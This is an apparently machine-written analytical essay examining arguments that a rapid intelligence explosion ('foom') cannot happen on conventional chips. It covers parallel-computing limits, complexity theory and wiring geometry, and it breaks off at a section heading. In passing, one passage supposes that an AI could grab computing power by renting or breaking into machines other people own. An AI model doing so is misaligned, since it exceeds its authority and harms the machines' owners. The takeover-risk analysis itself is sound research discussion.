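# Arguments against a rapid intelligence explosion on conventional computers, whatever their wiring

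## The claim and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in the ability of artificial intelligence, which would begin once AI systems did the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s, and people have disagreed ever since about whether it could happen and how long it would take. In the most extreme version, called "foom", one AI system improves itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or less. Some objections to foom depend on how engineers connect processors today and would no longer apply if engineers connected them differently. A stronger objection would hold for any arrangement of ordinary silicon chips.

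A bold statement of the stronger kind appears in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The thread began with a post about what an AI program would need in order to "go foom", or rapidly become far more intelligent. One participant remarked that some measures of computing, such as serial performance (how fast a processor carries out steps one after another), were showing signs of slowing down, which should worry anyone who expected exponential growth. The next commenter disagreed that slow serial performance was the obstacle, and wrote that algorithms can run massively in parallel on silicon if programmers know more computer science than most of them use. Brains connect their parts directly, while computers pass messages through a network of switches, and a method that divides well across one may look nothing like a method that divides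 well across the other. Few programmers learn to write for switches, and the commenter thought most of them wrongly assume that what they don't know how to do is impossible. For the same reason, the commenter thought that copying a human brain into software was a poor way to use silicon.

After making these concessions, the commenter wrote that there are other, "topology invariant" reasons to think foom is unrealistic on any conventional computing hardware, even if everyone used massively parallel algorithms that suit a switching network.

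The comment gives no reasons, examples or references, and "topology invariant reasons" is not the name of any established body of work. Its author and date are uncertain, so there is no obvious place to look for the missing argument. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) addresses a similar question. It surveys kinds of self-improving software and analyses the limits that computation places on them, but nothing links the commenter to that analysis or to any other. Assessing the claim therefore requires working out which reasons would count as topology invariant, and then whether they are sound.

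### Wiring and hardware

The topology of a computer is the pattern in which its processors and memories connect. *The ‘Route Packets, Not Wires’ Paper (2001)* gives a small example with eight modules. Joining every module directly to every other takes 28 wires (eight times seven, divided by two). Joining four modules to one switch, four to another, and the two switches to each other takes nine. With the switches, a message from one group to the other must cross three wires instead of one, and all such messages share the single wire between the switches. Direct wiring becomes impossible as the number of modules grows, so large machines rely on switches. Both patterns are used at small scale to connect the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work. Nvidia links groups of eight through switches, and AMD offers direct links from chip to chip.

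Engineers have not settled the matter for whole data centres either. The usual layout, "leaf-and-spine", has two layers of switches, with every switch in the lower layer connected to every switch in the upper one. Amazon's cloud division has claimed that a network needing fewer switches costs 27% less. *Goodbye, Leaf-and-Spine Networks?* (2026) is sceptical that any design can outperform a leaf-and-spine network at its best, but acknowledges that it may have missed something.

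A reason is topology-invariant if it would still hold after every redesign of this sort. For example, no pattern of connections helps with a task that contains a million steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. The argument that certain problems need a particular pattern of connections, which a room full of GPUs cannot rewire itself to provide, may be right, but it depends on topology because somebody could build that pattern. A related dispute on the forum, about whether a flat chip can carry a higher-dimensional pattern of connections, also depends on topology.

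The commenter's concession about parallel computing has held up well so far, because deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, runs easily across many chips. *Hardware Hedging* describes deep learning as an exception, since most important scientific problems are highly serial. It also suggests that AI training could become much more serial if someone found a method that learned better but was harder to divide among chips. The concession might not hold for such a method.

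"Conventional" hardware here means digital silicon chips, including GPUs, connected by electrical or optical networks. It excludes quantum computers, molecular computers and reversible computers (designs that would save energy by not erasing information). Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the possibility of an intelligence explosion, explicitly decline to assume that human-level intelligence can run on a classical Von Neumann architecture, the standard design in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory. A proof about silicon would therefore not refute their whole case. Still, the restriction does little to weaken the sceptic's position in practice, because today's leading AI systems all run on silicon.

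### Good's argument and the self-improvement loop

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good). He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when the paper came out, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The paper was based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according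 to a note by Good reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

The argument doesn't specify how quickly the machines improve or how large the gains are. Every step would still hold if each new machine took thirty years to build. And even if each machine designs a better one, intelligence need not grow without limit. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, its successor adds a half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none ever reaches 2. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but that conclusion depends on an assumption about the size of the gains.

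The process in which one machine builds a better one, which then does the same, is now called recursive self-improvement. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to cover both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds a wholly new system. He includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. On this definition, recursive self-improvement already exists in a weak form, since people have used AI to find better training algorithms, multiply matrices more efficiently and write code for new AI systems. Its existence is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

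Some early critics went further and said that the loop was nothing new. One of them, commenting on Overcoming Bias, the blog where much of this debate first took place, pointed to Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers already use computers to design computers, the critic argued, so past growth includes the feedback that was supposed to set the future apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of foom, countered this argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He argued that human brains had stayed roughly constant while the knowledge they worked with grew. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would also improve its ability to make further improvements, and he saw no reason to expect the old growth curve to continue after that. The disagreement is partly about how much progress comes from brains rather than from tools and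 accumulated knowledge. If most progress comes from tools, the loop has been closing gradually for decades, and an AI that does research would be one more step in that process.

### Three ways to close the loop

AI can improve AI by three routes, and they differ greatly in how long they take.

The quickest route is better software. An AI system finds a more efficient way to train or run AI systems, so the same chips can do more. Ord treats the total amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so a method that halves the computation each AI worker needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The new workers can start looking for the next improvement as soon as the software is ready. Each improvement still takes time for thinking, experiments and often a new training run, but it doesn't require manufacturing new hardware.

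Improving chip design is slower. An AI might finish a new design in an afternoon, but a fabrication plant would then need months to turn it into working chips. Making more chips is slowest once existing plants are running at full capacity, because new plants take years to build and depend on machine tools, power stations and a lot of ordinary construction. Robots might one day speed this up, but they would first have to exist in large numbers.

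Foom must therefore come from better software, at least in its early stages. The partial exception is that an AI could increase its computing power within hours by renting or breaking into machines that other people already own, but only until it had used up the world's existing stock of chips.

### Which claim is at stake

People who say that foom will not happen may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

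People who argue against a rapid intelligence explosion may mean that there will be no explosion at all. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* defends a view close to this: AI progress may accelerate for a while, but the feedback loop probably won't be explosive and "could easily peter out". To establish this, someone needs to show that the gains shrink fast enough, however much time the process has. Limits on speed don't help much, because a loop that takes a year to complete can still accelerate in the sense that each round brings a larger gain than the last.

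People who argue against a rapid intelligence explosion may mean only that there will be no explosion within days, a claim that takes much less evidence to support. If the rise from human level to far beyond it took ten rounds of improvement, and each round took three months, it would take two and a half years. Anyone who expects an explosion within days would have to show that fewer rounds are enough or that the rounds become drastically shorter.

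Or they may mean that there will be no explosion without new hardware, because software improvements on a fixed stock of chips would stall. An explosion could still come, but only as fast as factories could produce the hardware. If this is right, foom fails too, apart from whatever an AI could gain by taking over existing chips. The main challenge comes from people who expect a different kind of AI. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered, that the human brain proves such a thing is possible, and that an AI built on it would need "frighteningly little training compute". If so, existing chips would be more than enough. The brain does show that general intelligence can run on little energy, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone will find the equivalent program, or that an AI could find it in a week.

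The claim in the LessWrong comment, read literally, is that foom is not realistic on conventional chips. It covers only a fast intelligence explosion on that hardware, so it is compatible with one on silicon that takes five years, and with a very fast one on some other kind of machine.

Critics of foom have sometimes blurred these distinctions themselves. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* usefully breaks the case for worrying about AI into separate premises, but the first is that "fast, and therefore dangerous" self-improvement is logically possible. The "therefore" suggests that a slower process would be safe. Ord worries that self-improvement could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Both could happen over several years rather than days, so refuting foom would rule out the most abrupt scenario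 but leave these concerns.

Few specialists still defend foom, if *Foom & Doom 1* is right that most AI safety researchers place the scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". This is one writer's summary of the field and not a survey, although the writer disagrees with the majority and so had no motive to exaggerate its size. The scenario described there also includes a catastrophic outcome, so a researcher could reject it for reasons unrelated to processors.

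### What "foom" means

The participant who had raised the slowing of serial performance also complained, in the same thread, that "foom" was underspecified. One definition in circulation described an AI far smarter than anything else around and able to produce, in a short time, technology that would take humans decades. The participant pointed out that this describes a level of ability, not a rate of progress, and that an AI could reach that level gradually. The original poster offered a different definition, an optimisation process that optimises itself in an open-ended way. This definition also doesn't specify a duration. "Open-ended" was meant to exclude cases such as a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that makes itself faster only once, but the poster admitted that the word might simply reintroduce all the mystery.

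According to the summary in the rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky claimed that a process capable of improving other processes should either flatline or "foom" when applied to itself. The word imitates the sound of something going up very quickly, and it gave its name to his debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Hard Takeoff* illustrates the claim with a bond. If an investor sets the interest aside, the accumulated returns grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the investor reinvests the interest, growth depends on how much there already is, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and wealth grows exponentially, as *e* to the power *mt*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI which reinvested its intelligence in this way would either run out of improvements or quickly surpass humans. Growth at a pace humans could follow would require exactly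 the right law of diminishing returns, and he considered that unlikely.

One reader replied that *m* can take any value and that nothing in the equation separates fast growth from slow. With *m* equal to 1 per year, ability doubles about every eight months and grows a thousandfold in about seven years. With *m* equal to 100 per year, the same thousandfold growth takes 25 days. Predicting the speed therefore requires an estimate of *m*. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky had disclaimed any quantitative prediction of the path, and asked how he could then rule out six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. That distinction is fair, but the size of the gap still has to be estimated, and the analogy doesn't provide a way to do so.

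From here on, foom means a rise in one AI system's ability from about human level to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks, driven by its own improvements. Critics use the term in much the same way. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses it for a rise from the ability of a single human to that of a whole civilisation in "a matter of only days or hours". Some proponents use it more broadly and would include a rise over two years. They argue that a modern processor performs so many steps in a week that, on its timescale, weeks and years hardly differ. An argument that rules out foom in the narrow sense may therefore still allow a two-year rise.

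Takeoff speed is the more general notion of how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff that lasted a week would be fast and one that lasted twenty years would be slow, regardless of when it started. The starting point is also open to dispute. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* asked why takeoff was not counted as starting fifty years earlier, when people first used AI.

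Six reasons could stand behind the commenter's claim. None of them depends, at first sight, on a particular pattern of connections.

- Some work consists of steps that must follow one another, so beyond a certain point extra processors do not finish it any sooner.
- Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the parts of a larger machine must wait longer to hear from each other.
- Conventional chips use energy and give off heat with every operation, which limits how much computing anyone can do in one place.
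- Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, as a commenter on the rerun of *AI Go Foom* suggested, and the difficulty may grow faster than the AI's ability.
- Every round of improvement takes time to design, train and test, and that generation time may not shrink to hours.
- Research on AI needs computing power for experiments, which a larger number of AI researchers cannot replace.

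## What mathematics says about the limits of parallel computing

Parts of a task often have to wait for other parts, which limits how much extra processors can speed it up, even if messages between them take no time. This limit does not depend at all on how the processors are wired, and a real machine, in which signals take time to travel, can only be slower.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose that a job takes a year on one processor, and that a share *s* of the year goes on steps that must run one after another. The rest divides perfectly among *N* processors. The serial steps take as long as before, while the remainder shrinks from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)/*N*, so

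speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

As *N* grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. If 5% of the job is serial, 1,000 processors finish it 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. The year's work still takes at least 18 days. Finishing it in one day would require a serial share below 0.27% and a very large number of processors.

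Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued from measurements, without equations. For about ten years, "data management housekeeping" had made up about 40% of the instructions that computers executed in routine use, and this work appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that the overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

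The formula is arithmetic, but people have to measure the serial share, and nobody knows what it is for the work of improving an AI system. The 5% above is only an illustration.

The law also limits only the gain from adding processors, not the gain from making them faster. If the serial steps run ten times faster, the cap rises tenfold. With a 5% serial share, it goes from 20 to 200, and the year's work could take less than two days. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much. So the LessWrong participant's worry about slowing serial performance was relevant, even if it doesn't settle the matter.

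Foom is a claim about days, but serial depth counts steps, so comparing them requires knowing how long a step takes. A million serial steps take nearly 12 days at one second each and about 17 minutes at a thousandth of a second. If the slowest serial step in AI research is a person reading last night's results and deciding what to try next, an AI that decides in a minute removes most of the delay. If the slowest step is a long training run, where each adjustment to the model builds on the last, a faster-thinking AI doesn't help much unless it finds a shorter way to train.

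### Larger machines and larger tasks

The best-known reply to Amdahl came from Sandia National Laboratories, where researchers ran three engineering programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's law gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

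The researchers' results were consistent with the law, because they had enlarged the problems to suit the machine and the serial part had hardly grown. Gustafson argued that people nearly always do this when they get a more powerful computer. They make the grid finer or add time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore held the running time fixed and let the problem grow. If a job spends a share *s*′ of its time on serial steps while it runs on *N* processors, one processor would need *s*′ + (1 − *s*′)*N* times as long to do the same job. This ratio is the "scaled speed-up", and the formula for it is Gustafson's law.

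People sometimes treat the two laws as rivals, mostly because Amdahl's law uses the serial share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson's uses the share on many. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the example of a job that spends 60% of its time on serial steps when run on ten processors. Putting 60% into both formulas gives a speed-up of 1.6 from Amdahl and 4.6 from Gustafson. But on a single processor the parallel part would have taken ten times as long, so the serial steps would have taken only about 13% of the time. With 13%, Amdahl's law also gives 4.6.

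The laws give the same result for any given job, and Gustafson's point does not make a fixed job finish sooner. An AI with a thousand times as many processors could run a vastly larger experiment this week, but if the experiment has a week's worth of serial steps, the next one still can't start until next week. Larger experiments could still help a rapid intelligence explosion, because each might yield a larger improvement, and then fewer rounds would be enough.

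Even this gain may be smaller than it looks. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) points out that the work needed to solve a problem often grows faster than the problem's size. If the work grows with the cube of the size, 1,000 times as many processors can handle a problem only ten times as large in the same time.

### Work and span

Amdahl's law treats a job as one part that must run serially and one part that can be divided perfectly among processors. Most real jobs have more complicated dependencies, and two numbers describe them better. The *work* is the total number of operations. The *span*, or serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. If every processor performs one operation per step, *p* processors need at least as many steps as the work divided by *p*, and at least as many as the span, however large *p* is.

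In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that a machine can get close to these floors. If a job has *q* operations and would take *t* steps with unlimited processors, then *p* processors can do it in at most

*t* + (*q* − *t*)/*p* steps.

The proof follows the schedule for unlimited processors one step at a time. Where that schedule performs 250 operations at once, 100 processors need three turns, the last one half-empty. The waste is always less than one turn per step, and adding up the turns gives the formula. For a job with a million operations and a span of 1,000, a hundred processors need between 10,000 and 10,990 turns, and 10,000 processors need between 1,000 and 1,100. Even a million processors need at least 1,000. Brent explicitly ignored the time that processors spend communicating and fetching data, so better wiring can't lower these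 minimums.

The span is easy to overestimate. In the same paper, Brent proved that any arithmetic expression with *n* variables and constants can be rearranged to take only about 4 log₂ *n* steps, given enough processors. This holds even for an expression such as *a* + *x*(*b* + *x*(*c* + …)), which seems to require working outwards from the innermost bracket, one operation at a time. With 1,024 variables and constants, the rearranged version takes about 40 steps instead of about 1,000. It may need up to ten times as many operations, which is worthwhile if processors are plentiful.

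Span is therefore a property of a method, and somebody may find another method with a shorter span. In AI research, for example, recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time, gave way to transformers, which process all the words of a training text at once. To turn the span bound into a bound on foom, a sceptic would have to show that every way of improving an AI, including those nobody has thought of yet, contains a long chain of slow steps. Neither Brent's theorem nor Amdahl's law establishes this.

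### Problems that may resist parallel methods

Complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, and it tries to make statements about every possible method. A problem is in the class P if one processor can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Within P, the class NC contains the problems that a feasible number of processors can solve extremely quickly, in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size.

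The hardest problems in P are the P-complete ones. A fast parallel procedure can translate any problem in P into any P-complete problem, so a fast parallel solution to one P-complete problem would provide one for every problem in P. A standard example is working out an electronic circuit's output from its inputs, where each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. In their textbook *Limits to Parallel Computation*, Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) write that P-complete problems "all appear to lack highly parallel solutions".

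Nobody has proved that P and NC are different, so we can only say that some problems appear to be inherently sequential. The lecture notes *Parallel complexity theory* allow a "small chance" that such a problem has a fast parallel solution that researchers have been unlucky enough to miss. Most specialists think this is unlikely, because researchers have long tried and failed to find one.

A popular account, Microsoft's *p complete and the limits of parallelization*, goes much further and suggests that it may be "literally impossible" to get a significant benefit from extra processors on these problems. This is too strong even if P and NC are different. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes *n*² steps on one processor and *n* steps on many. For a problem of size one million, the parallel method is a million times faster, yet *n* steps is far too many to put the problem in NC. If P and NC are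 different, as is usually believed, P-completeness rules out the most extreme speed-ups as problems become very large, but leaves room for speed-ups that would matter a great deal in practice.

This theory is far from ruling out a rapid intelligence explosion. To do that, someone would have to write down "improve this AI system" as a formal problem, show that it is P-complete, and then show that a self-improving AI must solve it exactly, in the hardest cases and at large sizes. Nobody has done even the first of these. Some calculations useful to AI research are quite likely inherently sequential, but the theory doesn't show which ones or how long they would take. How hard it is to divide research among many AI agents is a separate question, which depends on evidence about research rather than on proof.

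### Problems that get steeply harder

Another argument is that the work some problems require grows so quickly with their size that extra computing barely helps, whether or not the work can run in parallel. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2 to the power *n* steps, a thousand times as much computing raises the largest solvable *n* by only about ten, however the computer is wired.

The technologist Ramez Naam used the idea to argue against a rapid intelligence explosion in two blog posts. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes and answers them. Naam's main example was computational chemistry. He argued that computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but simulating molecules was still hard because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. If the difficulty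 of designing intelligence grows the same way, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The 70% seems to come from taking a square root. If the difficulty of designing an AI is the square of its ability, an AI with an ability of 2 can cope with a difficulty of 2 and so design one with an ability of √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But by the same rule, a team with an ability of 1 could only have built an AI with an ability of 1, so the AI in the example could never have existed. Gwern's simpler objection is that an AI can always "design" an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

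Naam's second post used a better model, which a reader named Paul Baumbart had put into a spreadsheet. In this model, a designer of ability 1 can create an AI of ability 2. If the difficulty of creating an AI rises in proportion to its ability, each generation is twice as able as the last. If the difficulty rises with the square of ability, and each generation designs its successor from scratch with the same resources, the abilities run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never reach 4. Naam concluded that almost any rise in difficulty that is faster than proportional to ability prevents a runaway.

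This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the AI designs from scratch. An AI that improves its own design already has that design. If it only has to do the extra work of getting from its present ability to the next, the same square law gives about 1, 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and ability then keeps rising by roughly two units per generation with no ceiling, even though the problem is as hard as before. This is still not an explosion, because the growth is steady rather than accelerating.

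Gwern objects mainly that the spreadsheet holds resources fixed, when a capable AI could obtain more computing. In the from-scratch model with the square law, doubling resources every generation eventually makes ability double every generation too. The objection is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI will never become very capable, but it is a weaker defence of foom, which would have to run on roughly the chips that already exist. Better software could substitute for more chips, but complexity theory provides no estimate of how much better the software could become.

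Gwern's other replies concern the inference from hard problems to weak AI. Naam had pointed out that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, becomes exponentially harder as the number of cities grows. That is true of known methods if they must guarantee the exact answer in the worst case. In practice, people have solved an instance with 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Closing the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing, and hardly anyone needs to do it. Similarly, for protein folding, another of Naam's examples, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins well without simulating the physics of how they fold.

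Engineers can often change a problem instead of solving it. A self-driving car that sees less well than a human driver can carry a laser scanner, and a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor. Similarly, if an AI trying to design a better successor found one approach intractable, it could look for a kind of successor that was easier to design.

Two agents bound by the same complexity limits can also differ in ability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, notes that the limits on digital computation might plausibly apply to human brains as well. To surpass people, machines would need only better imperfect shortcuts than people have. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold had argued that computationally hard mathematics would always leave work for humans, and in the same passage he mentioned that computers play chess and Go at a superhuman level.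 Gwern answers that those games are hard in the same way as the mathematics that was supposed to remain for humans.

Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2,882. By the rating formula, Komodo should score 94% of the points against him in single games and, if there are no draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Someone who looked only at how many more positions Komodo could search might have expected a much closer contest.

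These replies seriously weaken the argument that complexity will keep AI near human level, but they do much less to show that AI could pass human level in a week. The chess example concerns how much an advantage is worth once an AI has it, not how quickly the AI acquires it. Approximation and changing the problem do affect speed, because they make improvements easier to find, but nobody has worked out how much easier. Gwern concludes that complexity classes offer "little guidance" about what AIs or humans can do, and that establishing a limit would require a far more detailed analysis, running from algorithms to performance on real tasks to resources. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt confident claims on either side.

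### Whether a program can add to its own information

Yampolskiy describes a proof by the programmer Matt Mahoney that appears to limit self-improvement severely. Mahoney defined a goal as a function that gives every possible output a score. A program has the goal if more running time can raise its score and never lowers it. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and the first scores higher in some given time. A recursively self-improving program *P*₁ writes *P*₂, which writes *P*₃, and so on forever, with each improving on the last.

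The proof uses algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Running the chain from *P*₁ to generation *n* produces *P*ₙ, so a full description of *P*ₙ needs little more than *P*₁ and *n*. The number *n* takes about log₂ *n* binary digits (bits) to write. The millionth generation can therefore contain only about 20 bits more information than the first, which is less than three characters of text. Yampolskiy infers from this that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

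The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion also requires that a more capable program have a longer shortest description. There are good reasons to think this is false. A commenter in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a discussion of a later version of the same argument, gives the example of *AlphaZero*, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. *AlphaZero* after one game and *AlphaZero* after 10²⁰ games have almost the same algorithmic complexity, because their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. Yet without further training, the second plays far better Go. Algorithmic complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and the dispute about foom is mostly about running time.

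Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Complexity and Intelligence*. A program a few hundred bits long might simulate a whole universe in which life evolves and civilisations build computers and do mathematics. Measured by algorithmic complexity, those civilisations contain no more information than the program, yet they could do a great deal that the program text alone could not. Adding "a bucket of random bits" to a mind would raise its algorithmic complexity without making it any better at mathematics.

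Mahoney had listed an early form of the argument in *Is there a model for RSI?*, which he posted in June 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He wrote that no machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Another member, Peter de Blanc, gave the counterexample of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first or simpler, so some machine must eventually produce a successor more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the counterexample but argued that the increase can only be small and doesn't matter, because complexity is the wrong thing to measure. A billion personal computers have about the same algorithmic complexity as one, but they are more useful.

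The proof also assumes that the program gets no new information from outside. In a message reproduced in Denis (2008), *Re: A model of RSI*, Mahoney wanted "self-improvement" to mean improvement without any outside information that was not available at the start, and he excluded machine learning and human education. He also conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a self-improving program from any simple program that does better with more time. Actual AI systems learn from large amounts of data and run experiments, so the theorem doesn't describe them. Gwern's point about changing the problem applies here too, since an AI may be able to measure something it can't deduce.

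One part of the argument survives. Facts that can't be deduced have to be observed, and observation takes time. An AI can't work out how a coin landed in another room, for example, and neither could a cleverer successor. How much this slows self-improvement depends on how many such facts an AI needs and how many it could get from existing data. In the same discussion, a commenter mentions the roughly 100,000 years of video on YouTube, which no AI had watched in full, as far as they knew.

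A more ambitious argument is that self-improvement is contradictory. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy supposes that a program cannot solve some problem and then rewrites itself so that it can. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yudkowsky compares this sort of reasoning to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been an excellent physicist. The argument relies on two meanings of "can". A program that could solve a problem in a thousand years by first building a better program cannot solve it today, but once the better program exists, perhaps that program can solve it in a day.

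### Resistance to better algorithms

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from an equation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Here *I* is intelligence, *O* is "optimisation power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall observed that resistance may rise too, since a system would use up the easy improvements first. If both rise linearly, their ratio approaches a constant and intelligence grows linearly.

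Linear growth could still be fast enough to count as foom, even though it is not an explosion. Suppose the AI gains one unit of ability per day, where a unit is the ability of the human team that built it. After a month it has thirty times the team's ability, although its growth never accelerated. Like Yudkowsky's equation for the reinvested bond, this equation does not specify the rate.

Benthall then tried to work out how high the resistance is for one central skill, prediction. In statistics, an ideal reasoner starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for different hypotheses, and updates it by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as data arrive. Such a reasoner could improve in four ways.

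- It could compute the update more accurately, but it can't do better than perfect accuracy.
- It could compute the update faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior. Benthall held that it has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is by definition whatever the reasoner believes before it has learned anything.
- It could get better data, where Benthall saw no upper bound, but the difficulty depends on the surroundings and not on the reasoner alone.

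He concluded that improving algorithms is prohibitively difficult, and that a system would mainly need faster hardware and more informative data to predict better.

The argument is weakest where it infers from a ceiling on performance that resistance to improvement is already high. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a system at 1% of what its hardware allows could still improve a hundredfold. Exact Bayesian updating is infeasible for most realistic problems, so every practical system approximates, and Gwern's point about approximation suggests there may be a lot to gain from approximating better. The claim about priors is also less restrictive than it sounds. Researchers choose a neural network's structure by trying several and keeping the one that learns best, which counts as using data in Benthall's terms. An AI could choose its successor's structure the same way.

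Deriving a limit on foom from Benthall's analysis requires knowing how far current algorithms are from the ceiling. Yampolskiy thinks today's systems are probably very far from the theoretical limits, and that an AI approaching them would look superintelligent to us even if it then stopped improving. Benthall called his analysis "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, although the paper's subtitle describes it as a refutation. His conclusion about hardware and data may be the most useful part for a sceptic, because both take time to obtain and an AI can't get either just by thinking harder.

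## What chips, wires and networks allow

Real processors take up room, and signals take time to travel between them. This adds delays that Amdahl's law and Brent's theorem leave out. LessWrong users argued about how serious these delays are and whether a clever enough pattern of connections could remove them.

### The dispute about flat chips

One commenter held that geometry limits every computer built from flat chips. If a chip has *M* memory cells, separate from the circuits that do arithmetic, the processor can reach only about √*M* of them per clock tick, because the cells fill an area but their wires have to cross its edge. A square block with a million cells along each side holds a trillion cells, and its edges have room for about four million wires if each wire is as wide as a cell. Each tick can then bring in only a few millionths of the memory. Stacking the cells helps, because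 wires can leave through a surface instead of an edge. A cube of a trillion cells has room for about 600 million wires, although it is much harder to cool.

Another commenter replied that "hyper-dimensional" connection schemes run efficiently on ordinary silicon and remove the problem. This commenter claimed that the theorems behind them dated from the 1960s and that a few companies had working versions but had not published the designs. A third participant asked how this could get around the limits of a flat printed circuit, and whether there was a paper. The second commenter compared the idea to building a hypercube in ordinary space, and conceded that there was no literature on putting it into practice.

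In a hypercube, every processor has a label made of *n* binary digits and connects to the *n* processors whose labels differ from its own in one digit. Engineers have built such machines. *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers* (Vitanyi, 1987) describes the Connection Machine, which had 65,536 small processors on 4,096 chips. Its makers joined the chips in a twelve-dimensional hypercube with 24,576 two-way wires. Software can also treat data as having any number of dimensions, and arrange the data so that items used together are mostly close together in memory.

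The second commenter was right that a flat chip, or a room full of them, can carry a higher-dimensional pattern. But relabelling the processors doesn't create more room for wires at the edge of a chip, so the first commenter's limit on how much can cross per tick still holds. A better layout of the data can reduce how often information has to cross that edge, which could well explain the private successes with large-graph analysis that the second commenter mentioned.

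Flat chips limit a computer's wiring moderately. If a machine has *N* parts, a three-dimensional layout allows about *N*^(2/3) connections between its two halves and a flat one about *N*^(1/2), so the flat machine has fewer connections by a factor of *N*^(1/6). *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, applies this to the brain's 86 billion neurons and gets a factor of 660, but the sixth root of 86 billion is about 66. The preprint argues that emulating a brain on GPUs is impractical, but it accepts that a large enough cluster could do it by brute force and that other kinds of AI may not need brain-like wiring. Memory makers already stack up to twelve layers of cells. Today's AI systems also run on flat chips, so their performance already reflects this limit, which makes it a poor reason to expect progress to stall just above human level.

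### Wires get longer as machines grow

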